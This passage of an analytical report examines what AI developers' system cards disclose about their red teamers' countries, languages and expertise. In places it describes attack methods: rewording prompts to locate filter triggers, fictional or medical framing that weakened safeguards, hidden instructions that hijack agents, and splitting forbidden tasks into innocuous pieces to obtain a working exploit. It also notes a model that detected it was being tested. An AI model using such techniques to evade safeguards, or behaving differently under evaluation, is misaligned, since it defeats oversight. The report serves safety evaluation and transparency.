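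Criticizing only the developers that admit a skew in their red teams could discourage others from disclosing one. But a general admission is easy to make, and some readers may assume that a company has dealt with a problem it knows about. Feffer and colleagues suggest that reports highlight the significant risk areas that the team knows it did not probe, which would be more useful. For GPT-4, OpenAI could have started by listing the languages that none of its testers used.

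## Country and language counts in the GPT-4o and Sora system cards

For two models released in 2024, OpenAI published numbers on its testers' backgrounds instead of a general description. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 external red teamers worked on GPT-4o, which can listen and talk as well as read and write. Together they spoke 45 languages and had "geographic backgrounds" in 29 countries. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that testers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 videos from Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions.

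### Four phases of testing for GPT-4o

External testing of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024 in four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 testers. In the first phase, testers had single exchanges with an early version by voice or text. In the second, they could also show the model images and hold longer conversations, and their version had some early safeguards. In the third, they tested release candidates. In the fourth, they talked to the final candidates in real time through the iPhone app, as customers would.

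The phases had 170 places in total, but some people almost certainly took part in more than one. OpenAI thanked 97 red teamers by name, plus three organizations, and it is very unlikely to have described 170 testers as "more than 100". If there were exactly 100, at least 30 of them must have worked on both of the last two phases, which had 130 places between them.

On May 13, OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) announced the model and mentioned more than 70 external experts. If these were the same testers the system card counts, the third phase had already begun, because the first two had only 40 places.

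Repeat testers can check whether OpenAI has fixed the problems they found earlier. But the overlap makes the totals harder to interpret, because OpenAI reported 45 languages and 29 countries for the whole team, not for each phase. The ten people in the first phase can't have covered many of them. If the team's only Yoruba speaker took part only in the second phase, for example, nobody tested the final candidates in Yoruba.

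### What is missing for Sora

OpenAI said Sora's testers were in nine countries, but it didn't name the countries or disclose how many testers there were or what languages they spoke. It thanked 20 people by name, along with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. OpenAI also thanked all 20 as red teamers for GPT-4o, so any Sora testers who hadn't tested GPT-4o must have come through Scale AI or gone unnamed.

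The figure of 15,000 videos measures effort. If the 20 named people made all of them, that would be about 750 each, but Scale AI's staff may have made most of them. Testers often repeated a request with small changes of wording to learn which words set off the filters, so the videos cover fewer risks than 15,000 different scenes would. Testers then used the most worrying video they had obtained as the starting point for something worse. These methods worked well. Testers discovered, for example, that a medical or science-fiction setting weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI added more protection.

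Readers could also confuse the testers with another group in the same card. OpenAI reported working with hundreds of artists, designers and filmmakers from more than 60 countries, mainly to make Sora more useful to them. OpenAI took some of the prompts for its safety evaluations from their early use of the model. But unlike the testers, people using Sora for creative work have no reason to try to make it produce prohibited content.

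### The Red Teaming Network

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it found testers. In September 2023 it openly invited applications to its Red Teaming Network (SiliconANGLE, 2023), whose members it could call on at various stages of a model's development. Applications closed on December 1, three months before testing of GPT-4o began.

OpenAI invited applications from around the world and promised to prioritize "geographic as well as domain diversity". Its criteria included fluency in more than one language and a background in a traditionally underrepresented group. Applicants didn't need technical skills or experience with AI. OpenAI would pay red teamers for their time, which might be as little as five hours a year. Much of the work would be confidential.

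This was a change from the recruitment for GPT-4, when OpenAI looked for people in particular fields without selecting for location. A Kenyan lawyer unknown to OpenAI could now apply, and being Kenyan would count in the application's favour. The educational skew was less likely to change, because applicants still had to show expertise or experience in a relevant field and had to find an announcement in English on the company's website.

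The call listed 26 fields of interest, from cognitive science and chemistry to biometrics and linguistics. In a footnote to the GPT-4o card, OpenAI listed the same 26 fields, in the same order, as the testers' "self-reported domains of expertise". A hundred people describing their work in their own words would not have produced that list. The most likely explanation is that many of the testers came from the network and had ticked boxes on its application form. OpenAI may also have given the same form to testers it recruited in other ways, or copied the list from the call.

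The match doesn't show how many of the GPT-4o testers belonged to the network, and OpenAI didn't mention the network in either card. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, an invitation to outside researchers, names the network as part of the company's external red teaming but gives no numbers for any model. The match also doesn't show how the testers were divided among the fields, so there could have been 40 computer scientists and one anthropologist. It is no evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about geography either, but the count of 29 countries is better evidence of that.

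### Languages spoken and languages tested

The number of languages that testers speak is the most they could have tested without help. They may have tested fewer, since some testers may have worked entirely in English.

The count also depends on how OpenAI defined speaking a language, which it did not explain. It may have included languages that people learned at school. Nine testers who each spoke five languages besides English could account for all 44 of the other languages, even if the remaining 91 testers spoke only English.

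The testers' own languages were probably a better guide to what they could test in GPT-4o than in GPT-4, because GPT-4o can hold spoken conversations. A tester who doesn't know Yoruba can paste a translated sentence into a text chatbot, but to test a spoken conversation they would need a recording or a synthetic voice, and they would not know whether the reply sounded natural. The number of conversations in each language would have been more useful still. OpenAI could probably have produced these figures, because it ran the first three phases through an internal tool and had testers' work from the fourth reviewed and tagged in one.

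### Backgrounds and locations

OpenAI counted testers' "geographic backgrounds" for GPT-4o and the countries where they were "located" for Sora. These can differ, since someone who grew up in Istanbul and now teaches in Boston has a Turkish background but is located in the US. OpenAI didn't explain whether it would count such a person under Turkey, the US or both.

Each fact is useful for judging different content. A fist with the thumb poking out between two fingers is obscene in Turkey, a good-luck charm in Brazil, and part of the "got your nose" game that American parents play with toddlers. The professor in Boston would spot the problem if Sora put this gesture into a cheerful video for Turkish viewers, even without living in Turkey. But someone living in Istanbul would probably be a better judge of a rumour that began there last week.

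GPT-4o's 29 countries and Sora's nine are not directly comparable, because a single team could have backgrounds in 29 countries and live in nine. Sora also seems to have had fewer testers, which alone would tend to lower the count.

### The effective number of countries

Even a clear count of countries leaves out how many testers came from each. The effective number of countries combines the count and the shares in one figure. If p₁ is the share of testers from the first country, p₂ the share from the second, and so on up to the last country, k, then

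effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity, and political scientists use it to count parties. The denominator is the chance that two testers picked at random come from the same country, if the same tester can be picked twice. The more concentrated the team is in one country, the larger this chance and the smaller the effective number.

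Suppose a team has 100 testers from 29 countries, with 72 from one country and one from each of the other 28. The country with 72 testers contributes 0.72², or 0.5184. The other 28 contribute 0.01² each, or 0.0028 in total. The sum is 0.5212, and one divided by that is about 1.9. By this measure, the team is slightly less varied than one split equally between two countries.

If every country had the same share, the sum of the squared shares would be 1/29 and the effective number of countries would be 29. A hundred people can't be divided equally among 29 countries, but three or four from each comes close.

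| Invented team of 100 testers from 29 countries | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 72 from one country, 1 from each of the other 28 | 0.5212 | 1.9 |
| 44 from one country, 2 from each of the other 28 | 0.2048 | 4.9 |
| 4 from each of 13 countries, 3 from each of 16 | 0.0352 | 28.4 |

All three teams fit the description "29 different countries," and the GPT-4o team could resemble any of them, because OpenAI didn't publish each country's share of the testers. Sora's lower count also doesn't prove that its team was more concentrated. If 20 people tested it, with 12 in one country and one in each of eight others, the effective number of countries would be 2.6, which is higher than for the first team in the table.

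The effective number doesn't account for how similar countries are, so it treats the US and Canada as no more alike than the US and Yemen. It also doesn't compare the testers with the users. It is highest when testers are spread evenly across countries, which would give Iceland as many testers as India. And it can undervalue a single tester. Including one Turkish speaker with 99 Americans barely changes the effective number, but the group may miss an insult in Turkish without that person.

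For developers, the main advantage of publishing an effective number, such as 4.9, is that it doesn't identify any testers. If a company instead publishes that it had one tester from Albania, people may be able to work out who it was.

### The case that the team really was broader

If OpenAI counted each tester under one country, the count of 29 countries means that at least 28 testers came from outside whichever country supplied the most. People usually describe only about six countries as both English-speaking and Western: the US, Canada, the UK, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. At least 23 of the 29 countries are therefore outside that group, and they supplied at least 23 testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote only that testers "typically" had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, which doesn't establish a minimum number from elsewhere.

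This minimum would be lower if OpenAI counted some people under two countries. A tester could also have a background in Ghana and a tie to the UK, so either phrase could describe the same group. Still, 23 people with roots in other parts of the world would be a considerable improvement on the one tester from Africa Murgia identified on the GPT-4 team.

#### Accents

Red teamers also noticed that GPT-4o sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent, which a team testing only in English could not have found. OpenAI connected this to possible bias towards certain accents and languages, and listed it among problems whose fixes were at an early stage or still in development.

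How much this shows about the team's variety depends on details OpenAI left out, such as which languages were affected and how many testers noticed. Many highly educated Americans know enough French to hear that the model speaks it like an American. The same observation about Amharic would be much stronger evidence of a varied team.

OpenAI built a filter to check that GPT‑4o was speaking in one of its approved voices and to cut off the conversation if it was not. According to a footnote in the web version of the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), red-teaming conversations in several languages showed that the filter worked better in some languages than in others. So at least some testers did use languages other than English.

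OpenAI tested this filter on a sample of roughly the 20 most-spoken languages, which would not include Dutch. Its red teamers spoke more than twice as many. The filter caught every meaningful change of voice in the sample, in English and in other languages, but OpenAI warned that it might cut off more conversations than necessary when people were not speaking English. Someone speaking Dutch could therefore get worse service even if the model never said anything harmful.

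Ahmad and colleagues report that the range of voices and accents in the red-teaming data helped OpenAI create tests of whether GPT-4o treats speakers differently depending on their voice. For the published version of these tests, OpenAI used 27 voices from a wide range of countries. The model did marginally worse on general knowledge and common-sense questions with these voices than with OpenAI's own system voices, but the difference was not significant. Its refusals didn't vary with the voice either. All 27 voice samples were in English, so the results don't apply to people speaking other languages, such as a Nigerian speaking Hausa.

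#### Five African languages

OpenAI did evaluate GPT-4o in Hausa, but only in writing. It worked with outside researchers and fluent speakers to test the model in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers translated two existing sets of questions, one on school science and one on common misconceptions. They also wrote new reading exercises in Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

On the science questions in Hausa, GPT-4 had scored 28.8%, not much better than guessing among four answers. GPT-4o scored 75.4%, compared with 94.8% in English. The gap with English was wider in Yoruba, where it scored 65.8%. (In the text of the card, OpenAI described a rise from 6.1% to 71.4% as Hausa's, but in its own table those scores belong to Amharic.)

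This evaluation is good evidence that OpenAI was paying more attention to languages it had served badly, but much weaker evidence about the red team. OpenAI thanked the ten people who worked on the evaluation under a separate heading, and none of them is among the 97 named red teamers. The questions also tested knowledge and reading comprehension, and a model that answers science questions correctly in Hausa can still write a convincing health hoax in that language.

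The higher scores made red teaming in these languages more important. A model that can barely follow a question in Hausa is little use to someone who wants to spread that hoax, but GPT-4o could follow most such questions.

### Neither card repeats the admission

OpenAI presented the make-up of its GPT-4 testers as a limitation. It did not do so for GPT-4o or Sora, although it said the GPT-4o red teaming built on the work in the GPT-4 card. The table shows what it disclosed for the two later models.

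| Field | GPT-4o (2024) | Sora (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | More than 100, of whom OpenAI named 97 | No total; OpenAI named 20 people and Scale AI |
| Places of origin, with shares | Backgrounds in 29 countries; no names or shares | Located in nine countries; no names or shares |
| Languages used in testing | 45 languages spoken; no list of those used | Nothing |
| Education and occupation | 26 self-reported fields; no numbers for each | Nothing |
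| Method of selection | Nothing in the card; the fields match the Red Teaming Network's | Nothing in the card; all 20 named people had also tested GPT-4o |
| Stated effect on the findings | None | None |

OpenAI did acknowledge related problems for GPT-4o. It wrote that future accent tests should include languages other than English, and that evaluations in underrepresented languages needed much more work. When some early users talked to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, OpenAI said that "more diverse user populations" would help it define the risk. This comes closest to the earlier admission, since the early users included red teamers. But it applies to only one risk, and OpenAI didn't say how these users had been too similar.

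For Sora, OpenAI acknowledged that age-estimation software can be less accurate for some racial groups, and that the model's videos had problems with body image and demographic representation. OpenAI mentioned no limitations, beyond these technical ones, that came from who had tested the model.

OpenAI may have left out the admission because it thought the network had brought in enough people from outside the English-speaking West that the admission was no longer true. That would not explain why it said nothing about education, since most of the 26 fields are academic subjects or professions.

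The GPT-4o counts are more precise than the GPT-4 admission, and the team behind them was probably more varied. But unlike the admission, the counts don't show the direction of any skew. The 29 countries aren't named, so a reader in Jakarta or Nairobi can't tell whether Indonesia or Kenya was among them.

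## What OpenAI's other system cards report about testers, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI did not make counts of red teamers' countries and languages a regular part of its system cards after GPT-4o and Sora. Six other cards, published between September 2023 and September 2026, contain no such counts. They cover GPT-4V, which added image input to GPT-4; three image generators; the video generator Sora 2; and GPT-6 Astra. In these cards, OpenAI reported details such as the names of individual experts, the companies that supplied testers, and the computing time spent on automated attacks, rather than the testers' backgrounds. OpenAI also published cards for other models between 2023 and the end of 2026, including o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these six don't establish exactly when each practice started or stopped.

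### GPT-4V and DALL·E 3: names without backgrounds

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) appeared six months after the GPT-4 card. OpenAI thanked 25 people by name but did not say how many external experts tested the model. It gave no detail about the testers' backgrounds except that those who tested medical advice had medical training. These testers warned that the model could mix up a patient's left and right when reading a scan. Scans conventionally show the patient as if facing the viewer, with the patient's left on the right of the picture, so a tester without medical training might have accepted the wrong answer.

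Testers found that the model identified the historical meaning of the Templar cross, but not its adoption by hate groups in the US. Only someone who knew about the American use could have reported this. OpenAI didn't discuss any symbol with a special local meaning in another country, but testers may have tried some, since the card includes only a few examples.

OpenAI gave much more detail about a different group, the blind and low-vision users who tried an app based on GPT-4V. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired people, tested the app with nearly 200 of them from March to early August 2023, and by September the group had grown to 16,000. They used the app for everyday purposes, so they weren't red teamers, but they did find faults. One reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that didn't exist.

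They also repeatedly asked for descriptions of people's faces, which OpenAI had been cautious about because of privacy and bias. In response, OpenAI began working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. Sighted red teamers would have had little reason to complain when the app refused to describe a face. This is the clearest example in the six cards of how the choice of testers affected what OpenAI learned, and OpenAI could report the relevant characteristic without identifying any of the users.

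OpenAI published its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) eight days after the GPT-4V card. It thanked 16 external testers by name, seven of whom had also worked on GPT-4V. Much as it had for GPT-4, OpenAI cautioned that red teaming was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment" of every risk, but it didn't repeat its earlier admission about the testers' education and countries.

OpenAI acknowledged that, without adjustment, DALL·E 3 produced a disproportionate number of people who looked white, female and young, and that its images tended to reflect a Western point of view. Images made by early users confirmed this, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to have it add more varied descriptions of people to vague requests. It didn't discuss whether its testers shared that point of view. If they did, they could easily have missed some of the problem. An American, for example, might see nothing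 unusual in a picture of a wedding with a white dress and a tiered cake.

### Scale AI and the Red Teaming Network

In two cards from 2025, OpenAI reported which pools its testers came from but not who they were. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator built into GPT-4o. The external red teamers came from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and from Scale AI, which had also helped test Sora. OpenAI called the group "vetted" but didn't explain the vetting or disclose how many came from each source. This time it thanked the red teamers only as a group.

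OpenAI tested the system internally first, which helped it decide what the external red teamers should focus on. It then turned thousands of the red teamers' conversations into an automated test. It also generated thousands more conversations by computer from its written policies and assembled a third set of prompts to reflect real-world use. With all safeguards on, the system avoided prohibited images in 97.1% of cases in the red teamers' set, 97.5% in the computer-generated set and 93.2% in the real-world set.

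OpenAI took the similarity between the first two figures as further evidence that its policies worked consistently across a range of conversations. The figures could also be similar because both sets of conversations covered the same topics, since OpenAI had given the red teamers a list of priority topics and based the computer-generated conversations on its own policies. The failure rate on the real-world prompts was more than twice as high, at 6.8%. Those prompts may have covered a different mix of topics, so the gap doesn't prove that the testers had missed anything.

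OpenAI also broke down some results by topic. The red teamers' set included 1,266 examples involving violent, abusive or hateful images, but only 25 involving instructions for illegal activities, compared with 309 in the computer-generated set. These counts show where human testing was thin. OpenAI could have counted the same conversations by language.

OpenAI acknowledged that people might use the image generator to bully someone "in ways that would only be apparent to the intended recipient". It planned to rely on users to report such abuse and to adjust its safeguards as new types appeared. That is sensible for private jokes, which no tester could anticipate. But other insults, like the picture of Daan as a pancake, may be obscure to OpenAI's staff and obvious to millions of other people. A tester familiar with such an insult could report it before release.

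In the overview of its second card from that year, the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI mentioned only internal red teamers, but in the section on red teaming it wrote that external testers from its network had also taken part. It didn't disclose how many there were, where they lived or what languages they spoke, and the acknowledgements name none of them. For the original Sora, it had at least given the number of countries the testers came from.

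The testers tried to make Sora 2 produce prohibited content in areas such as sex, extremism, self-harm and political persuasion. OpenAI then used thousands of prompts from red teaming to measure how well its filters worked. The filters blocked 95.52% of the prohibited political videos, for example. OpenAI didn't say which countries' politics these videos concerned. If most were about American elections, the figure would be a poor guide to how the filters would handle a false video about a candidate in Indonesia.

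### One expert for ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator released in April 2026, has no section on red teaming. OpenAI tested the generator's standard mode with 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce prohibited images. A model judged each result ten times, and the consensus was that 685 images broke the rules. OpenAI's filters caught 658 of these, or 96.1%.

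That percentage covers only the images that the judging model identified as violations. If the model classified a gesture that is obscene in Turkey as a harmless fist, the image would count as safe and the filters' score would stay at 96.1%. A Turkish reviewer could correct that judgement, but OpenAI didn't mention any human check of these results.

OpenAI did use a human reviewer for one narrow question, whether the model's images could help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances. It asked the model for such images, including infographics, and a bioweapons expert judged a few accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high biological capability.

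A single well-chosen expert influenced the safeguards for the whole product. OpenAI disclosed the expert's field, which is the most important thing for a reader to know for this question. Disclosing the expert's employer would also have helped readers judge independence. OpenAI mentioned no similar review by someone who knew a particular country's politics or ethnic tensions, although it warned that the model's greater realism could make political deepfakes more convincing.

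### Contractors and computing time for GPT-6 Astra

Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company named five outside organizations that tested the model:

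- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's knowledge of biology and its refusal of dangerous requests.
- Irregular, a security company, tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in files or web pages could hijack it, using 1,810 selected attacks.
- The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether it would attack systems outside its assigned task and how easily people could follow its reasoning.
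- Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage.

OpenAI also hired four private organizations, which it didn't name, to look for jailbreaks, or prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The four may include Gray Swan or Irregular. Their testers combined manual and automated methods and, unlike ordinary users, could see which safeguard had blocked them. OpenAI checked whether an attack made Astra do things that OpenAI's policies forbid, and then whether Astra still performed well enough to be dangerous. None of the organizations found a jailbreak that met both criteria.

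No failure was reported, so the value of this result depends on who was looking for one. For cyberattacks, privileged access and skill at breaking models probably matter far more than nationality. Language could still matter, since a filter may work less well in Hausa than in English. OpenAI didn't disclose which languages the attackers used. The criteria also limited the search to behaviour that OpenAI had already decided to prohibit.

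Automated attacks made up much of the remaining work. OpenAI estimated that one part of this testing took 200,000 GPU-hours, equal to almost 23 years of work by a single AI chip. The estimate leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so the total was higher. The automated searches found new ways to obtain help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. But GPU-hours measure effort, as the count of 15,000 videos did for Sora. They don't show how varied the attacks were, because a program can run for any number of hours on attacks written only in English.

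Later in September, OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on assistants powered by Astra. Internal and external testers posed as colleagues, online marketplaces and other automated agents to try to steal data or hijack the assistants. OpenAI described the testers as "highly technical" and very familiar with its systems, the card's fullest description of any human red teamers. Technical skill helps with hidden instructions and complicated attacks, but impersonation also takes local knowledge. For example, a tester in Ohio may not know how to write a convincing demand from the Indonesian tax office.

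OpenAI gave more details about the experts who helped it measure Astra's biological abilities, an imbalance similar to one Staufer and colleagues had noticed in other evaluation reports. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience set the human benchmark for one test, and 12 PhD experts did so for another. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set some of its danger thresholds and invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop. It can evidently report how many people took part and summarize their qualifications without naming them.

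#### Embedded assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would work with embedded assessors from four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Readers can look up these organizations, but they can't tell from the names alone who carries out a particular test.

OpenAI reported, for example, that Apollo's earlier work on Astra tested the model in six simulated settings over three days, and that Apollo could read its reasoning on two of those days. OpenAI didn't say how many staff took part or what their backgrounds were. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't strong evidence, because it had little time and Astra often showed signs of detecting that it was in a test.

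For this kind of work, Apollo's reservations matter more than where its employees grew up, which has little effect on whether a model falsifies data in a simulated research project. Embedded assessors may get more time, which would help with one of Apollo's two problems. More time would do little for the testing of harassment or election rumours unless OpenAI also asked the assessors to cover those subjects and they had people who could do it.

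### The six composition fields

The table below omits three of the six composition fields because their entries would be almost identical. None of the six cards lists the red teamers' countries or the languages they tested in, and none presents the make-up of the group as a limitation. The only effect of the make-up that OpenAI described was a benefit. For Astra, it wrote that repeat testers could refine their attacks from one model to the next.

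| Model | Number of red teamers | Education and occupation | Method of selection | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (2023) | No total; 25 people named | "Experts", some with medical training | Not explained | Not given |
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | No total; 16 people named | "Experts" | Not explained | Not given |
| GPT-4o image generation (2025) | No total or names | Not given | "Vetted" people from the Red Teaming Network and Scale AI | Thousands of conversations |
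| Sora 2 (2025) | No total or names | Not given | Internal staff and members of the network | Thousands of prompts |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) | None mentioned, apart from one expert who reviewed images | Bioweapons expert | Not explained | 3,112 prompts in an automated test |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No total; five organizations named, plus four unnamed | "Highly technical" testers for dots | Long-standing contractors for jailbreak testing | 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated testing |

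### Why the descriptions of people disappeared

OpenAI didn't explain in any of these cards why it left out the testers' backgrounds. It did give reasons for several changes in how it tests models, and some of those changes could have made these backgrounds seem less relevant or harder to report.

OpenAI also automated more of its testing. In 2025 it wrote that computer-generated conversations let it test its policies more thoroughly than people could alone. For Astra, it added that its internal red teaming benefited from access to the model's private reasoning and to the safeguards' policies. A developer that relies on programs has less to report about its testers, since a program has no country or degree. But people still choose the policies the programs work from, and the programs are likely to miss whatever those people overlook.

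OpenAI also concentrated on a few severe dangers. Its Preparedness Framework, the system it uses to track them, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and these make up a large part of the Astra card. OpenAI may have considered a tester's PhD in virology worth reporting and their nationality irrelevant, though it didn't say so. This would be reasonable for software flaws, which are the same in every country. It is a poor explanation for Sora 2, whose testers had to judge extremism and political persuasion, which vary between countries.

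Using contractors could also have made reporting harder. OpenAI says it hires the same organizations repeatedly because their testers get to know its policies and safeguards. But it probably knows less about the individual testers, since another company employs them. OpenAI could ask each contractor, as part of the contract, for totals of testers by country and language. These totals would be more important than for a one-off team, because rehiring the same contractors could carry any skew in their staff over to the next model.

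Confidentiality only partly explains what OpenAI leaves out about its testers. OpenAI said it withholds some details of its safeguards because they could help attackers, and that it keeps its scenarios for biological attacks secret for similar reasons. It didn't apply this argument to information about testers. Naming someone who has tested a model for bioweapons could put that person at risk, and contractors may want to keep their client lists private, but OpenAI could still publish anonymous totals without raising either concern.

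The purpose of the testing also seems to have shifted. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish between discovering new risks and stress-testing the safeguards against known ones. OpenAI described its DALL·E 3 testing as an exploration of what the model could do, whereas the four unnamed organizations that tested Astra were trying to break existing rules. A developer might reasonably care less about testers' backgrounds once the rules are settled, but the earlier exploration helped to settle them. A risk that OpenAI's testers overlooked in 2023 could therefore still be missing from the rules that contractors tested in 2026.

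None of these changes explains the first omission well. The GPT-4V and DALL·E 3 cards, published only about six months after the GPT-4 card, left out its admission about testers' backgrounds. At that time, OpenAI was still relying on individual experts and thanking them by name, and they were testing for bias and disinformation as well as weapons. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-4V testing built on the work for GPT-4, so it may have assumed that readers would apply the earlier admission to the later model.

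OpenAI's reporting didn't decline steadily after that either, since it published the counts for GPT-4o and Sora in 2024. The record may be uneven because OpenAI had no fixed rule about describing testers and the people preparing each card decided for themselves. This is an inference, but it fits the company's white paper, where OpenAI writes that a developer "might choose" to publish testers' backgrounds.

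## What other developers report, and what rules ask them to report

Anthropic published a table of red teamers' gender, age, ethnicity and education in a 2022 research paper, about six months before OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain no such breakdown. The type of publication may explain some of the difference, since researchers usually describe the participants in their studies.

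### Anthropic's survey of its crowdworkers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Between November 2021 and June 2022, they tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things. The workers chose their own topics, with a short list of examples to help. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. Anthropic released the 38,961 attacks for other researchers to study.

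Only 115 of the 324 workers (35%) completed the demographic survey. Of those, 82% were white, one person was Hispanic, and nobody was under 25. In the text of the paper, Ganguli and colleagues give slightly different percentages from those in their table, and compare them with the US Census. They report that 66% had at least a college degree, twice the national figure of 32.9%. So Anthropic's team was also skewed towards the educated, although the company had not set out to hire experts.

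The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. In the table, 74 people had a college or graduate degree, but 209 workers skipped the survey. The share for the whole team could be anywhere from 23%, if none of those 209 had such a degree, to 87%, if all of them did. Either extreme is very unlikely, but people who fill in optional surveys may differ from people who don't.

The table also counts workers, and some made far more attacks than others. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or some 620 each, compared with 28 each for everyone else. Applying the formula for the effective number of countries to each worker's share of the attacks gives an effective number of testers of at most about 77. It is possible that none of the 50 busiest workers completed the survey. Anthropic could not check, because it collected the answers anonymously and could not match them to attacks.

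Ganguli and colleagues named more concrete gaps in their red teaming than OpenAI did in its admission about GPT-4. The model had learned some Python, but nobody asked it to write malicious code, and they thought that sharing the task with more experts might have changed this. Anthropic's own staff got harmful answers by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Anthropic did not know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from a useless one.

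However, none of the gaps concerned other countries. The survey had no question about language, and the comparison with the census shows only how closely the workers resembled other Americans. Anthropic's filter for removing personal details from the data searched for US state abbreviations and Social Security numbers. This approach was sensible for American workers but would miss many foreign addresses.

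Judgements also varied within this fairly uniform group. Three Upwork workers re-rated each of 1,000 of the attacks. Agreement among the original attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ganguli and colleagues didn't test whether people's backgrounds explained the disagreements.

### Anthropic's cards for Claude in 2026

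Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. It has a short passage on crowdworkers, who still do some of Anthropic's adversarial testing. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe working conditions "regardless of location". The passage doesn't give the number of workers or their countries.

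For its tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic named organizations and reported how much work they did. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts, some of them automated. Gray Swan used an automated attacker. SecurityWeek reported that outsiders working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for ways around the safeguards of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.

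These figures describe effort, but Anthropic's account of the results also gives some evidence of the testers' skill, and for this kind of testing it is more informative than a list of nationalities. Trajectory Labs' staff broke forbidden tasks into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. In four sessions they got a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model.

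Anthropic gave more detail about the people in its biological and chemical tests. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0 out of 4, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. If Anthropic had hired only one of the three, it could have reported either result. This is a good reason to always publish the number of testers, especially when it is small.

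Another Anthropic exercise came close to measuring the effect of participants' backgrounds. Five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. In two teams the biologist was an expert in plant diseases, and in three a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. The experts did notice that combining several resistance genes had a drawback missing from the model's output. Five teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and the exercise compared academic specialities rather than countries. But developers could use the same design to compare testers who know a country's politics with testers who don't.

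#### Seven languages, with no named writers

Anthropic also tested whether the model would refuse harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. That figure combines all seven languages, so the model could have done much worse in one of them. For example, if each language had the same number of prompts, the model could have scored 96% in six languages and about 87% in Hindi.

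Anthropic didn't explain alongside these results who wrote the prompts, and it referred readers to the Claude Opus 5 card for most of its method. Who wrote the prompts matters because a Hindi speaker writing from scratch might think of threats that would be missing from a list translated from English.

For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts described a type of user, and another Claude model played that user. The scenarios included adapting a government's propaganda for new audiences. A language model can produce many variations on such a scenario, but the staff who wrote it decided which governments and audiences to include.

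Anthropic released the next version, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews many system cards, saw no meaningful changes in the system card's opening section, where the passage on crowdworkers had appeared in September. Anthropic still reported how many people took part in its biology exercises. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), 16 people worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on one about rare-earth elements.

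### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Google has described its outside testers mainly by their expertise. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it chose a small set of independent groups for their knowledge of particular risks, much as OpenAI had chosen its experts for GPT-4. The groups had access to a February 2024 version of the model for several weeks. They could turn the safety filters down or off and checked in regularly with Google's staff.

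A year later, Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that gave readers even less information. The AI governance expert Kevin Bankston complained to Fortune that it lacked key safety results, such as details of red teaming. He thought that Google either hadn't finished testing or had decided to hold the results back until the model was available to all users. The testers' backgrounds matter less when a card doesn't include their results. In its 2026 responsibility report, Google wrote that it red-teams its models and products and that internal and external experts helped develop its policies, but it was describing its general practice, not the testing of a particular model.

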